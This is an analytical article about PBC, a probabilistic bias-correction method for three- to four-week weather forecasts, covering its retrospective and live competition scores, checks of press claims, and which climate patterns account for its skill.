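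Because PBC takes little computation to train, the team could retrain it for every day in its tests, using only the observations and forecasts that would have been available by then. A weather service could likewise retrain PBC when its model changes or new observations arrive.

### What PBC can and cannot use

For each place, PBC uses only the model's forecast for the target week, the model's past forecasts, historical and recent observations of the same variable, and the calendar date. It runs no simulations and uses no weather data from neighbouring places, no indices of the MJO, El Niño or the polar vortex, and no data on snow, soil or sea ice.

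Suppose the model gives Boston the same probabilities on two dates with the same climatology and the same recent local weather, but the MJO is strong over the Indian Ocean on one date and absent on the other. Once trained, PBC would make the same forecast for both dates.

Almost all of the MJO's influence on PBC's forecast for Boston must therefore come through the input model. If the model simulates the wave train from the Indian Ocean to North America but runs too warm, PBC can remove much of the bias and keep the signal. If the simulated storms stall at the Maritime Continent and the forecast for Boston shows no effect, PBC cannot add the missing effect. NOAA's statistical forecast could, because it uses the state of the MJO directly.

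PBC corrects a forecast only after the model run has finished, so it cannot change how the simulated weather develops. ECMWF's *Sub-seasonal 9+1 member hindcasts* describes an experiment that instead makes corrections while the model is running. It adjusts temperature and horizontal winds at every time step, using average errors from 32 years of short-range forecasts. More realistic winds could change how a simulated wave train travels and what weather it later brings.

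The two earlier weeks in Persistence++ give PBC some indirect information about slow drivers. In the earlier example, a slow condition had two phases, and the warm phase raised the chance of a very warm week in Boston from 20 to 28 percent. A forecaster who didn't know the phase, but knew that one recent week had been very warm, could conclude that the warm phase was about 70 percent likely. That raises the chance of another very warm week to only about 23 percent, which is less than half the increase that knowing the phase would give. Local persistence should do better in parts of the tropics where El Niño has a stronger effect.

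Persistence++ might learn a regular local cycle. If the MJO passed a tropical site every 48 days, a wet week would tend to come about 24 days before a dry one and 48 days before another wet one. For week 3, the regression uses weeks that begin about 25 and 42 days before the target week, so it could give a negative weight to the more recent week and a positive weight to the older one. Real MJO cycles are less regular, so this effect is probably small.

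The events that Cohen compared to dominoes when speaking to Winn would usually happen in different places, as in the proposed chain from Siberian snow to cold further south. PBC's correction for Boston uses no information about the snow or the jet stream, so it can't account for that chain directly. The chain can improve PBC's forecast only if the input model simulates enough of it to shift its own forecast for Boston.

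Guan and colleagues write that PBC targets predictable errors and does not try to relearn the atmosphere's dynamics. Mouatadid and colleagues said of its forerunner that correction does not replace understanding the sources of predictability and representing them better in models.

The team's competition entry, MicroDuet, combined PBC with PoET, according to the team's own page on the contest, MicroEnsemble's *AI Weather Quest*. MicroDuet applied PBC once to ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and once to PoET's corrected version of it, then took a weighted average of the two results. PoET's neural network corrects all of the ensemble's runs together and includes convolutional layers, which combine information from neighbouring places. Some of MicroDuet's skill could therefore come from spatial patterns that PBC doesn't use.

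## Forecast trials: how much the method gained over climatology

Guan and colleagues first tested PBC on past years and then entered it in a live competition. In both trials it outperformed climatology and ECMWF's own debiased forecasts. The gains were consistent but small in absolute terms.

### Tests on past years

The longest test covers 2016 to 2024. Guan and colleagues applied PBC to ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for 939 target weeks, which began on Mondays and Fridays, and used ERA5 as the record of actual weather. They compared the results with raw and debiased forecasts from the same model runs, so any difference in score comes from the correction. Neighbouring target weeks overlap by three or four days, so they provide less independent evidence than 939 separate weeks would, but the nine years include both El Niño and La Niña.

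PBC raised the RPSS relative to debiased ECMWF by 26 to 38 percent for temperature and by 16 to 33 percent for pressure. Scores rose in every season and in about nine out of ten grid cells. For rainfall they rose in 98 percent of cells. Debiased ECMWF had almost no skill for rainfall, so a percentage gain would mean little, but PBC's scores were positive in both weeks.

ECMWF's raw temperature and pressure forecasts were worse than climatology, and PBC made them better than climatology. Its raw rainfall forecasts already had some skill, which PBC tripled. ECMWF's routine correction therefore helps with temperature and pressure but seems to make rainfall forecasts worse, so debiased ECMWF is a weak baseline for rainfall.

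The team's slides in ECMWF's *SON Awards Webinar* (2025) give absolute scores for 2024 for raw ECMWF and for PoET, the neural network that corrects ECMWF's ensemble. Guan and colleagues later reported in a preprint that PBC raised PoET's 2024 skill by 5–7 percent for temperature, 15–24 percent for pressure and 70–96 percent for rainfall. The last column below combines these figures, assuming that the slides and the preprint report scores for the same version of PoET.

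| RPSS in 2024 | Raw ECMWF | PoET | PoET with PBC (estimate) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature, week 3 | −0.076 | 0.189 | 0.20 |
| Temperature, week 4 | −0.098 | 0.167 | 0.18 |
| Pressure, week 3 | −0.090 | 0.098 | 0.11–0.12 |
| Pressure, week 4 | −0.117 | 0.066 | 0.08 |
| Rainfall, week 3 | 0.031 | 0.040 | 0.07–0.08 |
| Rainfall, week 4 | 0.016 | 0.028 | 0.05 |

PBC added only about 0.01 to PoET's temperature scores and 0.01–0.02 to its pressure scores, because PoET had already removed most of the bias. PBC improved the rainfall scores more than PoET had. The temperature scores are high for forecasts this far ahead, partly because 2024 was the warmest year on record and the baseline comes from the 20 years before it.

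For 2025, the team applied PBC to AIFS-SUBS, ECMWF's AI model, using 179 forecasts of 100 runs each. PBC tripled the model's skill for week-4 temperature and week-3 rainfall, and doubled it for week-4 pressure. The other three combinations of variable and week also improved. These gains are on top of a correction like ECMWF's routine one, which the team had already applied. However, low scores are easier to triple. Adding 0.04 triples a score of 0.02 but raises a score of 0.06 by only two-thirds.

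AIFS-SUBS was trained on 15 of the 20 years its hindcasts covered. An AI model may forecast more accurately for years in its training data, so PBC could have relied on it too heavily. If so, the 2025 test may understate how well PBC could perform with hindcasts from years outside that data.

Guan and colleagues also compared PBC's version of the ECMWF forecast with FuXi-S2S, a Chinese AI model built for the subseasonal range. Over 2017–2021, PBC's version scored higher in at least 96 percent of grid cells for every variable and week. The two sets of forecasts often covered different dates, so the comparison is less exact than the one with debiased ECMWF. It is also weak evidence about which underlying model is better, because the team gave FuXi-S2S only a routine correction based on its own hindcasts.

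### Extremes and floods

For extreme weather, the team used the Brier skill score (BSS), which works like the RPSS but covers a single event that either happens or doesn't. For the wettest quintile, it is

$$\mathrm{BSS} = 1 - \frac{\sum_g w_g\,(P_g - X_g)^2}{\sum_g w_g\,(0.2 - X_g)^2}$$

$P_g$ is the forecast probability of the event in grid cell $g$, and $X_g$ is 1 if it happened and 0 otherwise. The climatology forecast is always 20 percent. In the earlier Boston example, the chance of a very warm week was 28 percent in half the years and 12 percent in the other half. A forecaster who knew the correct chance each year would have a BSS of 0.04.

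Guan and colleagues call a week extreme if it falls in the lowest or highest quintile, which happens in two weeks out of five. In week 4, PBC raised the BSS of debiased ECMWF forecasts by 44–54 percent for temperature extremes and 35–95 percent for pressure extremes. In week 3, the gains were 31–35 percent for temperature and 15–41 percent for pressure. For rainfall extremes, PBC more than doubled the score in both weeks, but from a low starting point.

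The team also examined 543 floods from 2022 to 2024 listed by the Global Disaster Alert and Coordination System. It drew a box of 20 degrees of latitude by 20 degrees of longitude around the centre of each flood and scored forecasts of the wettest quintile inside it for the week beginning on the day the flood started. In the preprint, raw and debiased ECMWF often did worse than climatology in week 4, while PBC had a positive score in each of the three years. PBC's week 3 scores were also positive.

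A weakness of this test is that it includes only weeks with floods. Suppose 35 percent of the area in these boxes had a very wet week. A forecaster who knew nothing about the weather and always gave a 30 percent chance of a very wet week everywhere would have a BSS of 0.08 in the flood weeks. Over all weeks, the same forecaster would score −0.06, because false alarms would then count.

This trick alone can't explain PBC's skill, since PBC also beat climatology on rainfall extremes over all weeks, but the flood scores could still exaggerate that skill. The boxes are about 2,200 km from north to south, so a good score doesn't mean that PBC predicted where the flood would be. Predicting the location would also require information about rivers and soil.

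### What a live test adds

Retraining PBC for each date kept later observations out of its corrections, but the method's designers already knew the weather in the test years. For example, Persistence++ uses raw probabilities for ECMWF's rainfall forecasts and debiased ones for temperature and pressure. If the designers made that choice by checking which option worked best on 2016–2024, the scores for those years slightly overstate the method's skill.

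In a live competition, teams submit their forecasts before the weather happens, so nobody can tune a method to the outcome or pick a favourable test period afterwards. A live test also includes problems that a retrospective test can easily leave out. For example, the retrospective tests assumed that each week's observations were available as soon as the week ended, but ERA5 data arrive with a delay.

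ECMWF launched such a competition, the AI Weather Quest, in August 2025. Each week, teams forecast the same three variables for the same two periods as the preprint, on a global 1.5-degree grid. Each team may enter up to three models and train them on any data. ECMWF scores the forecasts against a preliminary version of ERA5 and adds up the errors over a 13-week season before calculating the RPSS.

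The PBC team, competing as MicroEnsemble, entered PBC and PoET separately, as well as a combined forecast, MicroDuet. For temperature, MicroDuet gives equal weight to the PBC-corrected ECMWF and PoET forecasts. For pressure it uses only the corrected PoET forecast, and for rainfall only the corrected ECMWF forecast. Its rainfall results are therefore a live test of PBC without PoET's neural network.

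### Autumn 2025 and winter 2025–26

In the first season, September to November 2025, MicroDuet came first for every variable in both weeks. It outperformed the debiased models of six national and international forecasting centres, the average of those six models, and three versions of ECMWF's AI model. Thirty-five teams took part, but only 13 submitted enough forecasts to qualify for the overall ranking.

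MicroDuet's clearest success was in forecasting rainfall. All six centres' debiased models did worse than climatology, but averaging them produced a positive score. MicroDuet scored twice as high as that average in week 3 and three times as high in week 4.

MicroDuet also led the overall ranking for both weeks in the winter season. Guan and colleagues write that it was the only model to beat the six-model average for every variable. But ECMWF (2026) called the leaderboard "close at the top" in a press release, with MicroDuet finishing just ahead of LPM in week 3. Lu Peng of the Jiangsu Climate Center in China, who developed LPM, gave its scores in ECMWF's *DJF Awards Webinar* (2026). The last row below is the simple average of the three variables.

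| RPSS in winter 2025–26 | ECMWF, week 3 | LPM, week 3 | ECMWF, week 4 | LPM, week 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature | 0.062 | 0.089 | 0.036 | 0.057 |
| Pressure | 0.056 | 0.047 | 0.020 | 0.001 |
| Rainfall | 0.013 | 0.065 | −0.005 | 0.046 |
| Average | 0.044 | 0.067 | 0.017 | 0.035 |

If MicroDuet finished just above LPM in week 3, its average must have been only slightly higher than 0.067. The winning forecast's squared error would then be about 93 percent of climatology's.

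LPM is much simpler than MicroDuet. It mixes ECMWF's debiased probabilities with a second set, made by comparing the model's runs with quintiles from ERA5. For temperature and pressure, it first subtracts the model's average error over the past three or four weeks from the runs. For rainfall, it leaves the runs uncorrected, so it in effect blends the debiased and raw forecasts. Lu said the rainfall method took fewer than 100 extra lines of code and runs in under ten seconds on an ordinary computer.

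LPM's rainfall scores suggest that much of the possible improvement over debiased ECMWF is easy to obtain, which makes PBC's result less surprising, though no less real. But for pressure, LPM did worse than ECMWF in both weeks and had almost no skill in week 4.

*The AI Weather Quest* (Talib, Loegel and colleagues, 2026) compared the best model of each type with ECMWF's physics-based model over the 26 weeks of both seasons. MicroDuet was significantly better for all three variables in both forecast weeks. The best purely data-driven model and the best hybrid showed few significant gains except for rainfall.

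They used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the 26 weekly differences in score by size and adds up the ranks of the weeks each model won. If the models were equally good, each should get about half of the total of 351. The difference is significant at the 5 percent level if the losing model gets 98 or less. MicroDuet could therefore pass even if it lost half the weeks, provided those weeks had the smallest differences.

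The test treats the weeks as independent, but a slow driver such as El Niño can make one model more accurate for many weeks in a row, so the evidence is probably weaker than the test result suggests. Talib and colleagues also picked MicroDuet for the comparison because it had scored best over those same weeks, which biases the comparison slightly in its favour. Still, six significant results out of six are hard to explain by luck alone, especially after the gains in the retrospective tests.

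The organizers are not entirely independent of the team. Joshua Talib and Jakob Schloer of ECMWF are co-authors of the PBC preprint, and Mouatadid sits on the competition's advisory board. But Schloer also leads a rival team. ECMWF publishes the scoring code, and its *DJF Period evaluation completed* (2026) announced the release of all the winter forecasts, so outsiders can check the scores.

### Spring 2026 and after

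MicroEnsemble was not among the top scorers that ECMWF chose to present their work after the spring season. ECMWF's *Awards Webinars* lists CMAandFDU (China Meteorological Administration and Fudan University), SBUHybrid (Stony Brook University) and IgnisNeuralis42.

On its ECMWF competition page, *MicroEnsemble*, the team says that a problem with its input data led it to submit "sub-optimal forecasts" that spring. It also says that downloads failed intermittently and that it worked on weekends because ECMWF's forecasts arrived late. If the team's explanation is right, the spring results are weak evidence of how well PBC corrects a forecast when it has the right data, but they do show that a weather service would need to guard against faulty inputs.

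In September 2026, ECMWF invited MicroEnsemble, CMAandFDU and a third team, CLINT, to speak at a webinar on the competition's first year. The competition continued that autumn under the same rules, and ECMWF (2026) plans to add forecasts of the MJO and tropical storms in the second year.

Scores from different seasons aren't directly comparable, because the weather is more predictable at some times than at others. The number of models that beat climatology rose during the first year, but ECMWF's *Advisory Board Meeting #1 Summary of results* (2026) attributes this mainly to new entrants. The number of established models with positive scores was fairly stable. Forecasts were particularly skilful during the 2026 El Niño and recent heat waves outside the tropics.

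### Checking the public claims

The doubling that Winn reported matches the preprint's result for AIFS-SUBS, not for ECMWF's physics-based model. On its website, MicroEnsemble, the team claims that MicroDuet doubles the skill of debiased ECMWF. That claim would fit Winn's "gold-standard" model better, but MicroDuet includes PoET as well as PBC.

The winter scores allow a rough check of the website's claim. Double ECMWF's average would have been 0.087 in week 3 and 0.034 in week 4, while LPM scored 0.067 and 0.035. Even LPM, therefore, roughly doubled ECMWF's average in week 4. In week 3, a doubling would have put MicroDuet well ahead of LPM, which is hard to reconcile with a close finish. The doubling may have been clearer in autumn, and much of it probably came from rainfall, where ECMWF scored close to zero.

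Winn's claim that the forecasts beat climatology "for the first time" is wrong on the preprint's evidence, since debiased ECMWF forecasts already did so for temperature and pressure, and raw ECMWF forecasts did for rainfall. In the competition, five teams beat climatology overall in autumn and seven in winter. It would be fair to claim that PBC beat climatology consistently for all three variables in both weeks, which is still uncommon. *AI Weather Quest at mid-year* (Loegel, Talib and colleagues, 2026) says that doing better than climatology three to four weeks ahead "remains challenging".

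The claim about "two to six weeks" also goes too far. If that range runs from day 15 to day 42, the preprint and the competition score only 14 of its 28 days and leave out the last ten, where skill is probably lowest. ECMWF's winter temperature score fell from 0.062 in week 3 to 0.036 in week 4. PBC might still improve forecasts for weeks 5 and 6, but these results can't show whether those forecasts would beat climatology.

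### What a few hundredths are worth

Winn's article opens with the February 2021 winter storms in Texas, after which power failures contributed to at least 246 deaths. Winn suggests that with more warning, energy officials could have brought in more natural gas. A simplified version of that decision shows how useful a forecast with a low RPSS can be.

Suppose a gas supplier can spend $1 million on extra fuel for a week about three weeks away. If it doesn't buy the fuel and the week falls in the coldest quintile, it loses $5 million. With climatology alone, the expected cost is $1 million either way.

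Suppose the supplier gets forecasts like those in the Boston example, with an RPSS of about 0.05. Half of them give a 28 percent chance of a very cold week, and half give 12 percent. The supplier does best to buy fuel only when the forecast is 28 percent, which reduces its average cost to $800,000. Perfect forecasts would reduce it to $200,000.

In 100 such weeks, the supplier would buy fuel 50 times and need it 14 times. It would be unprepared for 6 of the 20 very cold weeks, compared with 10 if it had chosen 50 weeks at random. But if the extra fuel cost $2 million, it would be worth buying only when the chance of a very cold week was above 40 percent. These forecasts never give a chance that high, so they would be worth nothing to the supplier.

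PBC adds less. A 30 percent improvement, typical in the retrospective tests, would raise ECMWF's winter temperature score from 0.062 to about 0.08. In this example, the higher probability would rise from about 29 to 30 percent, and the supplier would save about $30,000 more a week. Real forecasts vary more than those in the example, so much of their value would come in windows of opportunity, when the weather is more predictable than usual.

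Quintile forecasts would have been of limited use for the Texas storms, because they put a historic freeze in the same category as an ordinary cold week. PBC can use narrower ranges, but it would then have fewer past examples to learn from.

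## Attribution: which patterns account for the method's skill

In their preprint, Guan and colleagues report PBC's scores by variable, lead time, season and region, but not by the state of the MJO, El Niño or the polar vortex, so the evidence on which patterns matter is indirect. It suggests that PBC improves on ECMWF's debiased forecasts mainly through better statistics, and that the patterns contribute mostly through the forecasts PBC starts from.

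The preprint's percentage gains support the second point. They imply that ECMWF's debiased forecasts already had 72 to 79 percent of PBC's final skill for temperature and 75 to 86 percent for pressure. Those shares include most of the skill that ECMWF's model gets from the MJO or El Niño, and some of the skill that comes from the warming trend. The debiased rainfall forecasts, however, had almost no skill for PBC to build on.

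### Which conditions went with larger gains

The closest analysis to a breakdown by pattern is a study of PBC's forerunner, adaptive bias correction (ABC). Mouatadid and colleagues looked for conditions associated with larger improvements over debiased ECMWF in ABC's forecasts of US rainfall for days 15 to 28, made from ECMWF's model in 2018–2021. They scored forecasts by the correlation between predicted and observed departures from the 1981–2010 average, where 100 percent is perfect.

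The researchers considered 13 conditions that a forecaster could know on the day of the forecast: two patterns in the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface (about 5.5 km up), two in the height of the 10 hPa surface in the stratosphere, three in sea ice, three in sea surface temperature, the MJO's phase, an El Niño index and the month.

To divide the credit among them, the team used Cohort Shapley, which adapts a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings. Each player receives the average amount they add over all the orders in which the team could assemble. For $V$ conditions, the credit for condition $j$ on a given date is

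$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{V!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[v(S_{\pi,j}\cup\{j\}) - v(S_{\pi,j})\Big]$$

The sum runs over every ordering $\pi$, and $S_{\pi,j}$ is the set of conditions that come before $j$ in $\pi$. The value $v(S)$ is ABC's average gain on all dates whose conditions in $S$ resemble those of the date in question.

Suppose there are only two conditions. ABC gains 6 points on an average date, 10 on dates with the same MJO phase, 8 on dates with the same height pattern and 16 on dates that share both. The MJO adds 4 points if it is counted first and 8 if it is counted second, so its credit is the average, 6. The height pattern adds 2 or 6, so its credit is 4. Together they account for the 10 points by which dates that share both exceed the average.

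A related measure, Shapley effects, gives each condition's share of the variation in the gain over all dates. The most important conditions were the two 500 hPa patterns, the MJO's phase, one of the stratospheric patterns and the main sea ice pattern. A poster by Mouatadid and colleagues adds sea surface temperature. Neither list includes the El Niño index.

These results look encouraging for Cohen, a co-author, because they include the polar vortex and Arctic ice. The first 500 hPa pattern was most likely to improve the forecasts when the Arctic Oscillation was strongly positive, with low pressure over the Arctic, and least likely near the opposite extreme. The MJO was most likely to improve them in phases 2, 4, 5 and 8, and least likely in phase 1.

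However, the MJO's storms move steadily from phase 8 into phase 1, so a physical effect should change gradually between them. The jump from one of the best phases to the worst suggests that chance played a large part in the result.

### A rule for when to trust the forecast

Mouatadid and colleagues then counted how many conditions were favourable on each date, meaning that they fell in a range where they were most likely to help. The gain rose steadily with the count:

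| Favourable conditions | Share of forecasts | ABC score | Debiased ECMWF score | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any number | 100% | 20.9% | 15.3% | 5.7 |
| 2 or more | 81% | 22.3% | 13.1% | 9.2 |
| 4 or more | 32% | 24.7% | 8.2% | 16.5 |
| 6 or more | 6% | 29.7% | 10.6% | 19.2 |
| 7 or more | 2% | 45.0% | 17.5% | 27.5 |

They proposed using ABC when at least two conditions are favourable and debiased ECMWF otherwise. On the 19 percent of dates with fewer than two favourable conditions, the table implies a score of about 24 percent for debiased ECMWF and 15 percent for ABC. Following the rule would have raised the average score from 20.9 to about 22.7 percent.

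That improvement is probably overstated, because the team chose both the favourable ranges and the threshold of two using the same forecasts it then scored. Even meaningless conditions would show some effect under this procedure. If the dates were sorted into ten groups at random, ABC's gain would be larger in some groups by luck. Repeating this 13 times and counting how often each date fell in one of those groups would pick out dates with large gains. The last row of the table is also based on only about nine forecasts.

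The method of dividing credit has a similar weakness. Few dates resemble each other in all 13 conditions, so the credits for a date add up to nearly all of the difference between its gain and the average, including the part due to chance.

A more basic problem is that the gain is the difference between two forecasts' skill, so it also grows when debiased ECMWF gets worse. The gain is 10.9 points larger in the row for four or more conditions than in the first row. ABC's improvement accounts for 3.8 of those points, and debiased ECMWF's decline accounts for the other 7.1. In the forecast that the MJO's phase affected most, from September 2019, ABC mainly avoided ECMWF's strongly negative score. The favourable conditions may mostly be those in which ECMWF's model goes wrong, which is useful to know, but they may not be conditions that make the weather predictable.

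It is also uncertain how much of this applies to PBC, because ABC doesn't correct probabilities and the analysis covers only rainfall in one country. The associations can't show that a condition caused the gain, because conditions such as sea ice and the month vary together.

### Skill that needs no weather pattern

ABC includes a component called Climatology++, which PBC does not have. Climatology++ averages past observations from around the same time of year and uses neither the weather model nor the current weather. *SubseasonalClimateUSA* (Mouatadid, Orenstein and colleagues, 2021) scored it separately from ABC's other components over the United States in 2016–2020. In that study, ABC corrected a different model, the US weather service's CFSv2, and debiased ECMWF served as a comparison.

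| Correlation score | Temperature, days 15–28 | Temperature, days 29–42 | Rainfall, days 15–28 | Rainfall, days 29–42 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Climatology++ | 22.1% | 23.2% | 15.3% | 15.1% |
| Corrected CFSv2 | 30.9% | 26.9% | 14.6% | 13.9% |
| Persistence++ | 31.5% | 28.0% | 10.0% | 6.6% |
| ABC (average of all three) | 32.8% | 29.8% | 16.5% | 15.7% |
| Debiased ECMWF | 32.3% | 26.6% | 13.1% | 9.1% |

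For rainfall, Climatology++ beat debiased ECMWF and came close to the full method. This affects how to interpret the Shapley results. Climatology++ gives the same forecast for a date regardless of the MJO's state, but its advantage over ECMWF can still vary with the MJO because ECMWF's errors do.

The scores for Climatology++ hardly change between the two forecast periods, and the temperature score is slightly higher in the later one. Skill that came from the current state of the atmosphere should fade at longer lead times. Warming is one likely source of the steady skill. The score measures departures from the 1981–2010 average, so a forecast based on more recent years will usually be right to predict temperatures above that average.

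Another source of skill is noise in the baseline, which averages only 30 past values for each date. If those years happened to be dry at some place, the baseline is too low, and both the true long-term average and the coming rainfall will tend to be above it. A forecast of the true average everywhere would score about $1/\sqrt{31}$, or 18 percent, close to the 15 percent that Climatology++ achieved for rainfall.

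PBC's scores could contain a similar effect. Many of the 100 past weeks used to set the quintile edges overlap, so they carry about as much information as perhaps 20 to 40 independent weeks. A forecaster who knew the true long-term chance of falling below each edge, but nothing about the coming weather, would have an RPSS of roughly 0.025 to 0.05.

PBC can probably capture some of this. If an edge is too high by chance, more of the model's runs fall below it, and the raw forecast probability rises as it should. ECMWF's routine correction loses that information because it uses the model's own edges. This may help explain why the correction makes rainfall forecasts worse, and why PBC, which uses the observed edges throughout for ECMWF's rainfall forecasts, improves them so much. Scoring the same forecasts against edges from a longer, smoother record would show how large the effect is.

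The benchmark also tests the patterns more directly through MultiLLR, a statistical method that could choose among predictors including the MJO, El Niño, sea ice and stratospheric winds. Over 2011–2020 it scored 24.5 percent for temperature on days 15–28, while Persistence++ and the corrected CFSv2 both scored 32.4 percent. For rainfall, it scored 9.5 percent and Climatology++ scored 15.0 percent. Having the indices was not enough for MultiLLR to match these methods, though the patterns may still contain useful information that it failed to extract.

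Short tests can be misleading. Salient 2.0, a neural network trained on sea surface temperatures, did poorly over those ten years. But when Mouatadid and colleagues ran it on the dates of a 2019–20 forecasting contest for the western United States, only 26 in all, it beat every contestant at forecasting rainfall for days 15–28.

### Gains by season and region

If PBC's gains came mainly from the polar vortex, they should be concentrated in the northern winter and early spring, especially in Eurasia and eastern North America. Gains from the MJO should be largest around the tropical Indian and Pacific oceans, with smaller gains in North America in winter. Gains from El Niño should be largest in the tropical Pacific and in the regions its wave trains reach.

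The published gains are much more even. PBC's advantage over debiased ECMWF holds in every season and region, including those the vortex hardly affects. Guan and colleagues also map the bias remaining in each quintile, and PBC left less of it than ECMWF's routine correction did for both temperature and rainfall. One would expect such widespread gains from correcting a model that has biases nearly everywhere.

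The patterns could still contribute to the gains, making them larger in some places without being their only source. Even a clear peak in the tropics would be hard to interpret, because the warming trend also shifts the odds more there than elsewhere. A seasonal average also combines weeks when the MJO is strong with weeks when it is absent.

### The winter case studies

MIT News reported in January 2026 that the team's model had detected a possible mid-December cold surge on the US East Coast "weeks before such signals typically arise". Cohen said that, if validated, the forecast would show how combining Arctic indicators with AI could give earlier warnings. The article appeared several weeks after the event but did not report how the forecast had scored.

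The article's claim that the winning model used Cohen's Arctic diagnostics is hard to reconcile with the team's own accounts. Neither MicroEnsemble's page nor the preprint mentions a separate input for Siberian snow or Arctic ice. PoET uses all the variables in the archive of ECMWF's forecasts, so it could respond to an Arctic pattern that ECMWF's model predicts. The article may have conflated the competition model with Cohen's own winter outlook, which does use those diagnostics.

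The team's conference abstract, *Bridging the "Predictability Desert"*, describes further successes in forecasting extreme winter weather in the eastern United States and Europe. The team posted these forecasts on social media before the events, so the forecasts themselves did not benefit from hindsight. But the abstract does not report how many other warnings the team issued or how many cold spells it missed.

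Without those numbers, a success is weak evidence of skill. Suppose a team issues ten independent warnings of a week in the coldest quintile. Such weeks occur a fifth of the time, so a team with no skill would have an 89 percent chance of at least one success. A team whose warnings came true 28 percent of the time, as in the Boston example, would have a 96 percent chance.

Identifying the cause is harder still, because a cold week in Boston could follow a vortex disruption, an active MJO, both or neither. To show that Arctic conditions improved the forecasts, the team would have to compare all its warnings, including the failed ones, from years with and without those conditions.

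### Separating the sources of skill

PBC's skill has three likely sources:

- **Bias removal.** This explains much of the improvement over the raw temperature and pressure forecasts, most of which ECMWF's routine correction also achieves.
- **Past and recent observations.** PBC learns the warming trend, any lasting local conditions and perhaps some of the noise in the quintile edges. This source is probably most important for rainfall.
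- **Pattern signals in the input forecast.** These probably make up a good part of the temperature and pressure skill that the debiased forecasts already had.

The sources overlap. For example, a warm week caused by El Niño also shows up in recent observations.

An experiment could separate these sources of skill fairly well. Researchers would first retrain and score PBC with the model's forecasts swapped between years, for example using the mid-January 2017 forecast for mid-January 2020. The swapped forecasts would have roughly the same bias but no information about the particular week, so any remaining skill would come from observations and climatology. Refitting Persistence++ without the two recent weeks would then measure the effect of persistence, and removing the long-term trend from the temperature record would measure the effect of warming. The effect of removing one part depends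 on which others are still present, so the researchers could average the effects over all possible orders of removal, as Shapley's rule does.

Researchers would then sort the scores by the MJO's phase and strength, the state of El Niño and the strength of the polar vortex when each forecast was issued. If PBC mainly removes constant biases, its advantage over debiased ECMWF forecasts should be similar under all these conditions. If its skill over climatology depends on the MJO, that skill should be higher when the MJO is strong, and swapping the forecasts between years should remove the difference.

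The nine years of the main test contain at most about 70 MJO cycles, which may be enough for a rough answer about the MJO, but only nine winters and probably four or five major vortex disruptions. To say much about the vortex or El Niño, researchers would need to score PBC on the 20 years of hindcasts as well, leaving each year out of the training data when they test on that year.
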